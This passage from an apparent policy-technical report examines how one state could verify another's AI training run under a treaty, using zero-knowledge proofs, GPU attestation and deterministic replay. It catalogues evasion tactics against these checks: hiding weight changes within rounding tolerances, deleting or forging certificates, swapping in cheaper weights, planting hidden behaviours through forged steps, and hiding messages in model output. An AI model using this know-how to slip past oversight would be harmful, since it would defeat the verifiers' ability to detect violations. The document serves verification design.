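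Later systems covered neural networks. Akgül and colleagues describe zkDL as an attempt to make proofs of deep-learning training efficient by using the networks' structure. Kaizen (2024) proves full training steps, including the backward pass, for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. Proving each step takes nearly 15 minutes, so proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

| System | Largest model | What it proves | Proving time | Proof size | Time to verify |
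|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | About 1,000 weights | The whole training run | 600 s | 350 MB | 30 s |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million weights | Every step, with all weights changing | 882 s per step | 1.6 MB | 0.13 s |
| Liao and colleagues | 13 billion weights | One LoRA step | 122–249 s | Not reported; commitments take 136–233 MB | 1.9–3.7 s |
| Akgül and colleagues | Not reported | Every LoRA step | 17–31 s per step | 4.1 MB for the whole run | 0.18 s |
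| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion weights | A property of the final weights | 41–59 s at 1.1–1.5 billion weights; 131 s at 13 billion | 17–20 MB at 1.1–1.5 billion weights | Under 0.5 s |

The proving times exclude the commitments, which took another 156 to 554 seconds to make in the system that Liao and colleagues published in 2026 as *VeriLoRA*. For their slowest model, proving and making the commitments took more than 13 minutes in total. The training step also used only one example, whereas a normal batch contains many.

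*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, which shares an author with that work, later measured the same system on the same type of chip. With 2,048 tokens, the step took 253 seconds to prove for a 7-billion-weight model and 327 seconds for a 13-billion-weight one. Verification took 40 and 47 seconds, more than ten times as long as Liao and colleagues had reported. Verification still took about 12 seconds with 64 tokens, so shorter inputs do not explain the gap.

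The results of Akgül and colleagues look better than any of these, but they need independent confirmation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists the size of their model as not reported. Akgül and colleagues also describe batches of 64 examples, yet their proving times are several times shorter than those of Liao and colleagues for one example. Their system trains in fixed-point arithmetic to suit the proof, which raised the model's perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text, by 2% to 3%.

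In *zkLLMPoT*, the prover commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the prover proves what error the model makes on it. The proof covers only a forward pass, not any training steps, so the computation it needs does not depend on how long training took. The published times are sums of separate measurements on artificial data, not timings of a complete proof for a real model.

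Such a proof could help State B check an agreed limit on a model's capabilities, but not a limit on compute, because a model trained with a hundred times the permitted compute could pass just as easily. None of the systems in the table has proved a training step that updated all the weights of a billion-weight language model.

### How large is the overhead?

A much-quoted estimate, from a footnote in Baker and colleagues, is that proving a computation in zero knowledge takes about 500,000 times as long as running it. The estimate is for inference, not training. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove inference on a 13-billion-weight model, and Baker and colleagues treated this as the time for one token. Ordinary inference on the same chip produced 668 tokens a second, so on that assumption proving a token takes 803 × 668, or about 536,000, times as long as generating it.

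But *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* says the 803 seconds covered a pass over 2,048 tokens. Dividing the overhead by 2,048 brings it down to about 260 times. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the ordinary speed is probably for generating text one token at a time, and chips process existing text faster. In direct measurements from the same work, proving one layer with zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as running it.

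The proving overhead is greater for training. In Liao and colleagues' work on a 7-billion-weight model, a LoRA step took 5,000 times as long to prove as to run with 64 tokens, and 11,000 times as long with 2,048. These figures exclude verification and one-off setup. They would be a poor guide to full training, in which the prover must handle updates to every weight.

Inference proofs are also improving quickly. Attestable, a company that sells them, reports proving 53 tokens a second on one chip for a model with 31 billion weights. That is about 20 times zkLLM's speed per token, with a newer chip and a larger model. Nobody has reported a comparable speed for training, where speed would matter far more if the prover had to cover every step. Proving only a random sample of steps would reduce the amount of proving.

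### What the proof still reveals

State B has to know which equations the proof covers, or A could prove that it had correctly run some other program. Those equations reveal the number of layers and the size of each matrix. Baker and colleagues note that the systems they reviewed hide the weights but not the architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive. Akgül and colleagues' design also makes the loss function, optimiser and learning-rate schedule public. A proof can therefore protect A's weights and data but still reveal parts of its training method that A would want to keep from a rival.

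Even if B knows the architecture, it cannot be sure how much computation the model required. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes an attack on proofs of inference in which a provider keeps the declared architecture but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. The proof still passes because every equation holds. This could matter if B uses declared work to account for A's chip time. A could declare that it had used the chips to run a large model, run the smaller equivalent instead, and use the remaining time for an undeclared training run.

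## How can trusted hardware vouch for a training run?

Trusted hardware can show State B which chips ran State A's training, because each chip signs a record of the software it is running. A replay tests State A's transcript and a zero-knowledge proof tests its equations, but neither identifies the chips. Signing takes almost no computation, and most of the effort goes into stopping the machine's owner from interfering.

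Chip makers built these features for cloud computing. A hospital that rents a server, for example, wants to be sure the cloud company cannot read its patient records or change its program. Under a treaty, A both owns the machine and runs the program, so secrecy matters less. B mainly needs to know that A cannot alter the declared program or its results once the program has started.

### One attestation, step by step

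Engineers call the chip's signed record an attestation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces the attestation process on the H100, a Hopper-generation chip from NVIDIA. NVIDIA keeps much of the design secret, so the researchers pieced the process together from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages.

1. **Key.** At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip, where ordinary software cannot read it. NVIDIA also signs a certificate for the matching public key, which identifies the chip as genuine.
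2. **Secure boot.** When the chip starts, permanent code checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on. Altered firmware fails the check and does not run.
3. **Measurement.** The chip hashes its firmware and settings. It mixes some of these hashes with its secret to derive a second key, the attestation key, and uses the first key to sign a certificate for it.
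4. **Report.** The verifier sends a random number. The chip returns a report with 64 measurements, signed with the attestation key. As Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, explain, the report also includes the random number, so A cannot send an old one.
5. **Check.** The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a tampered driver could supply a false one, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the others. It then compares the measurements with NVIDIA's list of expected values and rejects the chip if any of them differ.

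B now knows that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, but the GPU's report does not identify the training program. That program starts on a CPU inside a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host cannot read it. Intel and AMD processors sign their own reports on what the virtual machine loaded at startup.

Even this may not cover the training program. Schambach and colleagues point out that a cloud administrator can use ordinary management tools to enter a running virtual machine, so they added a module to the virtual machine's operating system that hashes the machine-learning application and signs the result.

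B also needs to know that the CPU and GPU reports come from the same machine. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of rented servers that puts the GPU report inside the CPU's report before the CPU signs it. Each server has to answer a new challenge about every 72 minutes, which would mean about 600 checks in a 30-day run. A separate service releases the key to the server's encrypted disk only if the startup software has the expected hash, so a server with modified startup software cannot open its disk.

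### From signed reports to a training history

Ordinary attestation identifies which software a machine loaded, but B also wants to know which data the software used and which weights it produced. Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates for this purpose. Secure boot would keep a layer of system software permanently in place, and that layer would sign a statement about each job, for instance that a particular model came from particular code and data.

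For State A's run of 10,000 segments, the certificate for segment i could look like this:

Sign(H(code), H(dataᵢ), H(cᵢ), H(cᵢ₊₁), nᵢ)

Here H is a hash function, cᵢ and cᵢ₊₁ are the checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, and nᵢ is the number of operations. B would check every signature and, as in replay, compare the checkpoints where segments meet and at both ends of the run. B would also confirm that the total number of operations is below the limit.

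All 10,000 certificates would total only a few megabytes and would cover every segment, whereas replay usually covers a sample. B would not see any weights or data. Nobody would have to repeat the computation, so rounding differences would not matter.

The hard part is making sure the certificates are true, because weights and data are just numbers in memory to the system software. In the outline by Baker and colleagues, A declares whether a job is training or inference and where in memory its weights and data will be. The system software then checks whether the job behaves as declared. In training, for example, the weights should be involved when the chips combine their results.

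The software cannot assume that whatever enters the cluster is the training data and whatever leaves it is the model, because A could generate training data inside the cluster or hide a forbidden model in a harmless-looking output. For difficult cases, the software could sign a log that B tests later on a trusted cluster. Developers have released a limited open-source version of workload certificates, but Baker and colleagues still list reliably identifying code, weights and data as an open problem.

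A could also delete certificates that reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest several defences:

- The chip keeps a count of its certificates in secure storage, and B asks for a signed copy of the count.
- Each certificate records the chip time it covers. B compares the total with the time available on A's known chips.
- The chip limits its own functions unless it receives regular confirmation that B has the certificates.

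A could also cheat by connecting logging chips to chips that keep no log. To prevent this, each chip could exchange data only with neighbours that prove they run the required software. B also needs to know that the software was present throughout the run, since A could remove it between checks. One proposed safeguard is a counter that goes up whenever the chip runs without approved firmware and can never go down.

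### What current chips protect

The certificates would be of little use if A could change data as it moves between chips. Current hardware protects some of these paths better than others, and protection improved greatly from Hopper to its successor, Blackwell.

Both generations encrypt the link between CPU and GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory. The chip relies on the memory being inside its package and on a firewall that keeps the host out. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's whole block of control registers. With protection on, 99.78% of reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned other values, and NVIDIA has not published what most of the registers do. Gu and colleagues also found that the host could alter some unencrypted control data to reorder certain commands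 or make the GPU skip them.

Hopper and Blackwell differ most in how they protect NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server. On Hopper, NVIDIA offers a mode that attests eight GPUs and the four switches between them but leaves NVLink unencrypted to improve speed. On Blackwell, NVIDIA supports NVLink encryption across up to eight GPUs.

Connections between servers are still a problem. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network card, so the data have to pass through the CPUs at both ends.

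| Where the data are | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted, behind a firewall | Encrypted, according to Chrapek and colleagues, who did not test it |
| Links between GPUs in one server | Unencrypted | Encrypted for up to eight GPUs |
| Links between servers | Slower route through the CPUs | Slower route through the CPUs |

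NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, that extends protection to a whole rack at close to normal speed.

### What the protection costs

Most measurements are for inference. The training results are fewer and vary much more.

| Use | Hardware | Model | Overhead | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | One H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
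| Inference | One H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35–63% | Schambach and colleagues |
| Inference | One B200, standard software | Qwen3, 8 billion | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference | Eight B200s, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | Eight B200s, 16-bit numbers | 41 billion | 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | Eight B200s, 8-bit numbers | 41 billion | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |
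| Training | Eight B200s | About 43 billion, mixture of experts | 11% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | Four GPUs | GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion | 41.6 times as long; 3.03 times after tuning | Lee and colleagues |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing vendor, but their method is careful because they ran each workload on the same server with protection on and off. They found that protection barely slows calculations inside the GPU. For inference, much of the overhead comes from the CPU sending work to the GPU, because each submission takes at least 12 microseconds longer. Standard software also has to wait for every new token to be copied back. Bundling the submissions and copying in the background reduced the overhead on a single GPU to under 1%. Poorly adapted software may also explain the high H200 figures, which fell as the batch size rose from 1 to 64.

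Training is harder because the GPUs must combine their gradients at every step. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the usual method, in which GPUs pass pieces of the gradient around a ring. With n GPUs this takes 2(n − 1) rounds, so 4 GPUs need 6 rounds and 8 GPUs need 14. In each round, the sender encrypts its piece and attaches a tag that reveals any change. The receiver decrypts the piece and checks the tag.

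Training software normally sends gradients in many small batches while the backward pass is still running, which hides most of the delay. With protection on, securing each batch adds time. Across the models Lee and colleagues tested on four GPUs, protection made a training step take 8.68 times as long on average. Larger gradient batches reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL from 41.6 times to 3.03 times.

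B doesn't need the gradients to be secret from A, but skipping the encryption and keeping only the tags may not save much, because Lee and colleagues identify the tag calculation as the part that GPUs cannot easily run in parallel.

The B200 results are much better, probably in large part because its NVLink encryption slowed these exchanges by only about 10%. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the training overhead to encrypted communication. The overhead was higher with 8-bit numbers because communication took up a larger share of each step.

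No one has published the overhead of trusted hardware for a frontier-scale training run. The largest test here used eight GPUs in one server, and Meta used 2,048 times as many for Llama 3.1 405B. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers or the time needed for attestation.

Traffic between servers could be the main obstacle. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes a second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 without protection. Sending one copy of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take about four and a half minutes at the lower speed, instead of about 20 seconds. A real run spreads its traffic over many connections, but each would be slower. A new standard called TDISP should allow protected direct transfers between GPUs and network cards, although the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

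### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report identifies the software that A loaded, but B still has to check whether that software complies with the treaty. Somebody has to read the source code, as with replay, and also build the program from it and confirm that the hash matches.

The program that copies prepared weights out of its "data" passes every replay, and trusted chips would also sign certificates for it, because it really did run. A would still need to do the real training somewhere. If B can account for all the time on A's known chips, A would have to use hidden ones.

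Most measurements also describe the software only as it was when it loaded. A program with an approved hash could later read new instructions from a file, or A could exploit a bug in it. Repeating the attestation every 72 minutes might not reveal either, because the hashes of the startup software would stay the same.

Attestation cannot detect chips that send no reports, including older models such as the A100, which has no trusted execution environment. B therefore still needs a register of chips and a way to search for missing ones. Baker and colleagues describe a stronger option, in which chips block forbidden workloads or stop working without a regularly renewed licence. This could make hidden chips useless to A, but only if the chips had these controls built in and A could not remove the controls.

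Trusted hardware can also interfere with other checks. If B has installed network taps, encryption between chips would prevent B from reading the traffic. Baker and colleagues suggest that A could disclose the keys to a limited set of chips under its supervision, or leave confidential mode off during normal operation. If A leaves it off, B loses some of the protection described above.

### A small enclave that checks an untrusted GPU

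A verifier may not need every GPU to be trusted. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) use an enclave, which is a protected area on a CPU, to check an ordinary GPU by repeating some of its work. They designed the system for differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data. It does this by capping each example's contribution to the gradient and adding random noise. The noise makes the model worse, so a company has a reason to leave it out.

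Each training step works as follows:

1. The enclave, which holds the official weights and random seeds, tells the GPU which batch to use.
2. The GPU calculates the capped gradients, averages them and commits to the result.
3. The enclave then makes a secret random choice. With a probability of 10%, it marks the step for recalculation.
4. The enclave releases the seed for the noise, and both sides update their copies of the model.

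The GPU can continue training while the CPU checks the marked steps in the background. The enclave issues a certificate only after every marked step has passed.

Ge and colleagues tested this with one GPU and a protected virtual machine with 64 CPUs. On fine-tuning tasks for small language models, training took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than without checks. Training entirely inside the enclave would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. When they raised the share of checked steps to 15%, the overhead rose to between 11.7% and 30.2%, because on the larger models the CPUs could no longer keep up.

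If the GPU forges M steps, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9^M, which is 10% for one step, 65% for ten and 99.5% for 50. In tests on six tasks, forging 50 steps to weaken the privacy protection improved the model's score by less than one point on five tasks and by about 2.3 points on the sixth. Ge and colleagues therefore argue that a company would gain little from cheating on so few steps.

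State A might have other aims, such as planting a hidden behaviour, and a few forged steps could be enough for that. Ge and colleagues similarly concede that forged steps aimed at one person's data could in theory reveal far more than those in their tests. Their system also caps each example's contribution, which limits what a forged step can do, and ordinary training has no such cap.

CPUs and GPUs round numbers differently, so the enclave has to tolerate small differences between its results and the GPU's. A cheater who controls the GPU could use that tolerance to push the model slightly in the same direction at every step. To limit this, the enclave adds up the differences it finds and stops the run if the total gets too high. It also recalculates, at higher precision, any step with an unusually large difference. For GPT-2, these rules leave at most a 5% chance that a cheater could make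 small changes equivalent to more than about 9.5 fully forged steps without being caught.

The design would need major changes for a frontier run. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B would not fit in the test machine's 512 gigabytes of memory, and CPUs would be far too slow to recalculate its training steps. A trusted cluster of GPUs could do the checking instead, which would amount to replay during the run. B would also have to monitor the untrusted GPUs in some other way, because the enclave receives only the gradients they send back and has no record of what else they are doing.

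## Why do repeated runs give different numbers, and which route tolerates that?

If State B's inspectors replay one of State A's segments, they will usually get slightly different weights, even if A has been honest. Computers round most results, and the total rounding error depends on the order in which they add numbers, which can vary between runs. Inspectors who use replay have to account for these differences. Most zero-knowledge systems avoid them by using a different kind of arithmetic, and they matter little for trusted hardware.

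### Addition depends on order

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100,000,000 the available values are 8 apart, so a computer that adds 1 to −100,000,000 has to round the answer back to −100,000,000. The same three numbers can therefore give two different sums:

- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

Rounding errors in training usually affect only the last few digits, but training involves an enormous number of sums. An AI chip splits a long sum among many small processing units and then adds up their partial results. Several things can change the order:

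- **Matrix multiplication.** The software picks a routine, called a kernel, to suit the size of the matrices. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that inference usually gave identical results every time on the same chip model with the same software and batch size. Changing the batch size generally changed the results. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of NVIDIA's CUDA software changed a model's internal values by 1–5%.
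- **Attention.** Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. In its backward pass, many processing units add to the same gradient, each as soon as it finishes. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, explain that the finishing order varies from run to run, so the gradient does too.
- **Communication.** GPUs add their gradients together at every step, in an order that can depend on how many machines there are and how they are connected.
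- **Chip model.** Different generations of chip group additions differently and use different approximations for functions such as exponentials. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, add that Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default.

Donaghy and colleagues call a computation deterministic if it gives the same bits each time on the same machine, and reproducible if it also gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware. Reproducibility is much harder, and replay needs it only if the inspectors use different chips from the prover.

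### How small differences grow

A rounding difference in one step slightly changes some of the weights. The next step calculates its gradients from those weights, so the difference spreads through the model. If each step enlarged the difference by 1%, it would be about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same model on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They used the same software version and random seed and turned on the deterministic settings, but the weights moved further apart as training went on. This growing difference is also why Jia and colleagues could replay single steps closely but not a whole run. Models trained on different GPUs can be equally accurate overall and still give very different predictions.

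### What a tolerance lets through

An inspector can replay short segments and accept small differences, but a cheating prover can hide changes within those differences. In the ResNet-20 tests by Jia and colleagues, the threshold for single-step replays had to allow about 0.001 of the distance between two independently trained models. A prover that pushed the weights by that much in the same direction at every step could in principle cover the whole distance in 1,000 of the run's 78,000 steps. Later training would probably undo some of the push, but every replay would still pass because each one starts from the checkpoint the prover has already altered.

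Cankaya points out that a tolerance also gives cheaters an excuse. A prover could run modified software, process extra data alongside the declared batch or hide messages in a model's output, then blame any small discrepancy on rounding.

Bit-exact replay removes this allowance, since a single wrong bit counts as a mismatch. The inspectors can also compare hashes instead of measuring how far apart two sets of weights are. However, it is difficult to get two honest runs to match exactly.

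### Recording the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues let different chips add numbers in different orders, then remove the resulting differences. The trainer calculates in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits. Two chips' 64-bit results are usually so close that both round to the same 32-bit number.

Occasionally the results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If the chips were rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 would become 2 and 2.5001 would become 3. For values near a boundary, the trainer records whether it rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds the same way. For values far from a boundary, the trainer records that the auditor can ignore the entry.

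They tested this by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and fine-tuning GPT-2, which has 117 million. Every pairing of the three GPU types gave identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The compressed records took up 91–96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 18–20 megabytes for GPT-2.

The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer could not predict which outputs would need them, so it had to record an entry for every output. Each GPT-2 step processed only 512 tokens. At the same rate, a batch of four million tokens would produce about 140 gigabytes of records per step, even for this small model.

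A dishonest trainer could also choose rounding directions to suit itself. If it could round either way at 20 points in a step, it could pick from about a million slightly different results. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would not let it plant a backdoor of its choice, because every one of those results still comes from the declared data and settings. They leave open what else a trainer could achieve this way.

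### Fixing the order

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) makes every chip add in the same order. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so its software, RepOps, calculates many entries at once but adds the terms within each entry one by one. Training a Llama model with about 1 billion weights took 67% longer with RepOps on an A100, and 374% longer on a T4, a GPU with much less memory. This version worked only in 32-bit arithmetic and on one GPU at a time.

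*Verde* also includes a procedure for settling disputes between two trainers who ran the same program and got different results:

1. Each trainer sends a referee hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
2. Both trainers rerun the interval just before it, with 20 more closely spaced checkpoints. They repeat this until they have narrowed the dispute to a single step.
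3. Both send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation that differs.
4. The referee checks that operation's inputs and, if necessary, recomputes it.

With 20 checkpoints per round, each trainer repeats less than 6% of the run. The referee accepts the right result if at least one trainer is honest.

State B cannot expect anyone to repeat A's whole run, but it could use the same procedure within a replayed segment. The trusted cluster would act as the second trainer. If its result differed from A's, a small computer could find the first operation where the two computations differed.

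Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, later extended RepOps to a whole training cluster. They trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100s. Anyone can replay one of its 80,957 steps on a single GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and compare the results bit for bit. The software fixes the order in which the GPUs combine their gradients. It also derives the data order from the seed alone, so changing the number of machines does not change the batches.

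This took about five times as much compute as optimised ordinary training. Much of the overhead probably comes from making very different kinds of chips produce the same results. If the inspectors use the same chip model and software as A, they need only determinism, which adds far less overhead.

### Copying the order

Cankaya leaves the prover's software unchanged. The verifier runs a program on ordinary processors that reproduces every rounding step of an NVIDIA GPU. To match an A100, for example, the program adds eight products at a time to the running total and cuts off surplus bits. It reproduces the chip's approximate exponential function with a 4-gigabyte table that lists the output for every possible input.

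In tests on the language model Qwen3-4B, the program matched every value it checked in the feed-forward layers on four NVIDIA chip models. It also matched all 71 million values in a test of an attention block. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes similar work on reproducing GPU matrix multiplication on ordinary processors.

For this to work, the prover has to record the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the batch size each time it ran the model. The rounding errors then become evidence of which software and chips the prover used, because different software or an undeclared type of chip would usually produce different errors.

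But Cankaya tested only inference. Some training software adds gradients in whatever order they arrive, and recording the settings isn't enough to reproduce that order. Emulation would also be too slow to replay large segments. At the processor speed Cankaya assumes, and with emulation at least ten times slower than ordinary calculation, a single processor would take about 18 years to replay one 100-step segment of State A's run. Emulation could still be a good way to check one disputed operation, especially if B doesn't trust any available GPU.

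### What determinism costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the cost of determinism on a Llama model with 7 billion weights, trained on eight H100s in one server:

| Length of each training text, in tokens | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

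The backward pass of attention causes nearly all of the overhead. It takes 23% to 82% longer when deterministic, and its share of the work grows with the length of the text. Deterministic matrix multiplication added about 0.8%, and communication added almost nothing in this setup.

Making attention deterministic slows it down because the processing units have to wait their turn to add to a gradient. Qiang and colleagues found that this reduced the speed of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, by up to 37.9%. Their scheduler, DASH, reduces the waiting by having the units work on different parts of the gradient at different times. It made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. Even if that largest speedup applied to the worst slowdown, the program would still run about 20% below its original speed.

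Making tensor parallelism deterministic could slow training further. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each layer among several GPUs, which must then combine their results at every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that NVIDIA's fast method for combining results inside a server was not deterministic for messages above 128 megabytes. The deterministic alternatives reduced bandwidth by 64% or 89%. They estimate that the faster alternative could add 6–10% to the time per step, although the GPUs might avoid most of this delay by calculating and communicating at the same time. They have not measured the effect on a full training step.

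During inference, the same prompt can produce different answers even when a model always picks the most probable next word, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. The company wrote kernels whose results for one prompt do not depend on how many others the chip is processing. Estimates of how much these kernels slow inference vary widely. Cankaya puts the loss of speed at about 20%, while *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts it at 61.5% for the first version and about 34% after the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, optimised it.

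According to Cankaya, the technical report for DeepSeek-V4, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a set of deterministic kernels with minimal overhead. DeepSeek built them for a frontier model, so they are better evidence about production use than the early research prototypes.

### From a demonstration to a production run

A run on eight GPUs in one server is much easier to control than a run on thousands, such as Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B. In a run that size, machines fail, and engineers replace them, install updates and change how the work is divided. Training software also merges operations and recalculates some values to save memory. Any of these changes can alter the order in which numbers are added.

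Even Donaghy and colleagues, who planned for reproducibility from the start, spent about 1.7 of their 29.5 days on failures and other engineering issues. They also found that their 8-bit attention program was producing zero gradients in one part of the model, and the fix, too, had to be reproducible on every supported chip.

B could let A change its software between segments of the run, as long as the transcript records which version A used for each segment and the trusted cluster has a copy of every version. Replaying a segment requires only the version used in it. This would take a lot of careful record-keeping, and one missing setting could make an honest segment fail.

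Developers also want determinism for their own reasons. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, say it is increasingly standard in industry because it helps engineers find out why a run has gone wrong. If so, a treaty would require better records of something many developers already do. Still, the 1.6–8.2% range is probably optimistic for a run that relies heavily on tensor parallelism, and Open-1B used only 48 GPUs.

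### Why rounding breaks proofs

Freivalds' check, the quick test for matrix products, rejects honest floating-point results because they are rounded. Suppose each matrix contains one number and the chip keeps three significant digits. The chip multiplies 1.01 by 1.01 and rounds the answer from 1.0201 to 1.02. If both answers are multiplied by 10,000 to make them whole numbers, the correct product is 10,201 and the chip's answer is 10,200, so the check rejects it.

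The verifier multiplies 10,201 and 10,200 by the same random number r and compares the results. The difference is 10,201r − 10,200r = r. Since r can be any number in the finite field, this small rounding error can produce a difference of any size. The verifier cannot fix this by accepting small differences, because a serious error would produce an equally random difference.

Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem.

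Fixed-point systems represent values as whole numbers, check the exact product and prove the rounding separately. This works well if the model also trains in fixed-point arithmetic, as in Akgül and colleagues' system, but the developer then has to accept any loss of quality.

AI chips can also multiply 8-bit integers and add the products exactly, in any order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that Freivalds' check would work directly on this arithmetic, but that no frontier model trains entirely this way. Open-1B used 8-bit integers for much of its arithmetic, and its final training loss differed from that of an ordinary 16-bit version by about 0.2, or about 22% in perplexity. Switching to integers could therefore leave a developer with a worse model.

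One option is to **prove each rounding decision** by including equations for how the chip rounded every result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition, and the proof can no longer use the shortcut that lets Freivalds' check run with so little computation. The equations also have to match how the chip actually rounds. Their design assumes standard rounding to the nearest value after each addition, but Cankaya's emulator has to add several products together and cut off the extra bits to match the chips it emulates. A proof system based on the standard rule would reject some honest results from those chips.

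A proof system could accept approximate results, but ordinary sum-check relies on exact equality at a random point. If the verifier accepts values that are merely close, a cheating prover can shrink its error a little in each round until it falls within the tolerance. In 2025, Bitan and colleagues worked out how to limit this shrinking for a single sum.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to calculations with many layers of additions and multiplications. Its protocol has two error limits, Δ₀ and Δ. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose result is within Δ₀ of the exact answer, and very probably rejects any result more than Δ away. The protocol gives no guarantee for results between the two limits.

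The gap between the limits Δ₀ and Δ may be a serious problem for training. In the analysis, the gap in bits grows roughly with L log₂ S, where L is the number of layers of arithmetic and S is the number of operations. For 1,000 layers and 2⁶⁰ operations, that product is 60,000 before constants and other factors, while GPUs usually calculate with 16 or 32 bits. The true requirement may be much lower, because the analysis shows only how much precision is enough. The result is theoretical so far, and it measures errors against the exact answer, which ordinary training never calculates.

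### Trusted hardware doesn't need matching results

Trusted execution avoids most of these difficulties because nobody has to repeat the calculation. A can use the fastest kernels available, even if they would give different results on a second run.

Rounding matters again if B wants an independent check, as with the enclave that Ge and colleagues designed. B would have the same problem if it replayed the training to test A's certificates, unless A had also trained deterministically.

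### When the hardware makes a mistake

Even a deterministic program can give a wrong answer if a cosmic ray or a defective circuit flips a bit. Engineers call this silent data corruption when it doesn't trigger an error.

A large run may suffer several such faults. Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B to silent data corruption. That figure covers only faults that Meta noticed, so the true number may have been higher. If six undetected faults fell in different segments of State A's run, a bit-exact audit of 459 random segments would have about a 25% chance of finding at least one.

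The consequences depend on how B checks the run:

- With replay, usually only the segment containing the fault fails. Later segments still match, because they start from the weights that the fault produced.
- With a proof of every step, A cannot prove the faulty one. It would have to return to the last correct state and repeat the training from there.
- With trusted execution, the chip would probably sign the wrong result as usual, since the correct program was running.

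Cankaya's system overview describes the problem this creates for a treaty. The threat of detection loses much of its force if A can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if B treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya therefore calls for tests to find out what false alarms look like, and for an agreed procedure that gradually gives investigators more access until they can identify the cause of a mismatch.

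Investigators could start with the dispute procedure from *Verde*, which can trace a mismatch to one operation, and then repeat that operation on the original chip and on others of the same model. A random bit flip should not happen again, while a defective chip may repeat an error that the others don't make. A single wrong number would also look very different from the widespread changes caused by undeclared data or different code.

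A prover could still deliberately change a few numbers and blame the hardware. B can make this harder by counting the mismatches. If it found three in 100 random segments, its best estimate would be 300 faulty segments out of 10,000, far more than B would expect from Meta's six reported faults. The two sides could agree on an acceptable rate beforehand and investigate anything above it.

A can also reduce its risk by rerunning some steps during training and correcting any faults before it commits to the results. But a rare, small and deliberate change could still look like an accidental fault, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing the two as an open problem.

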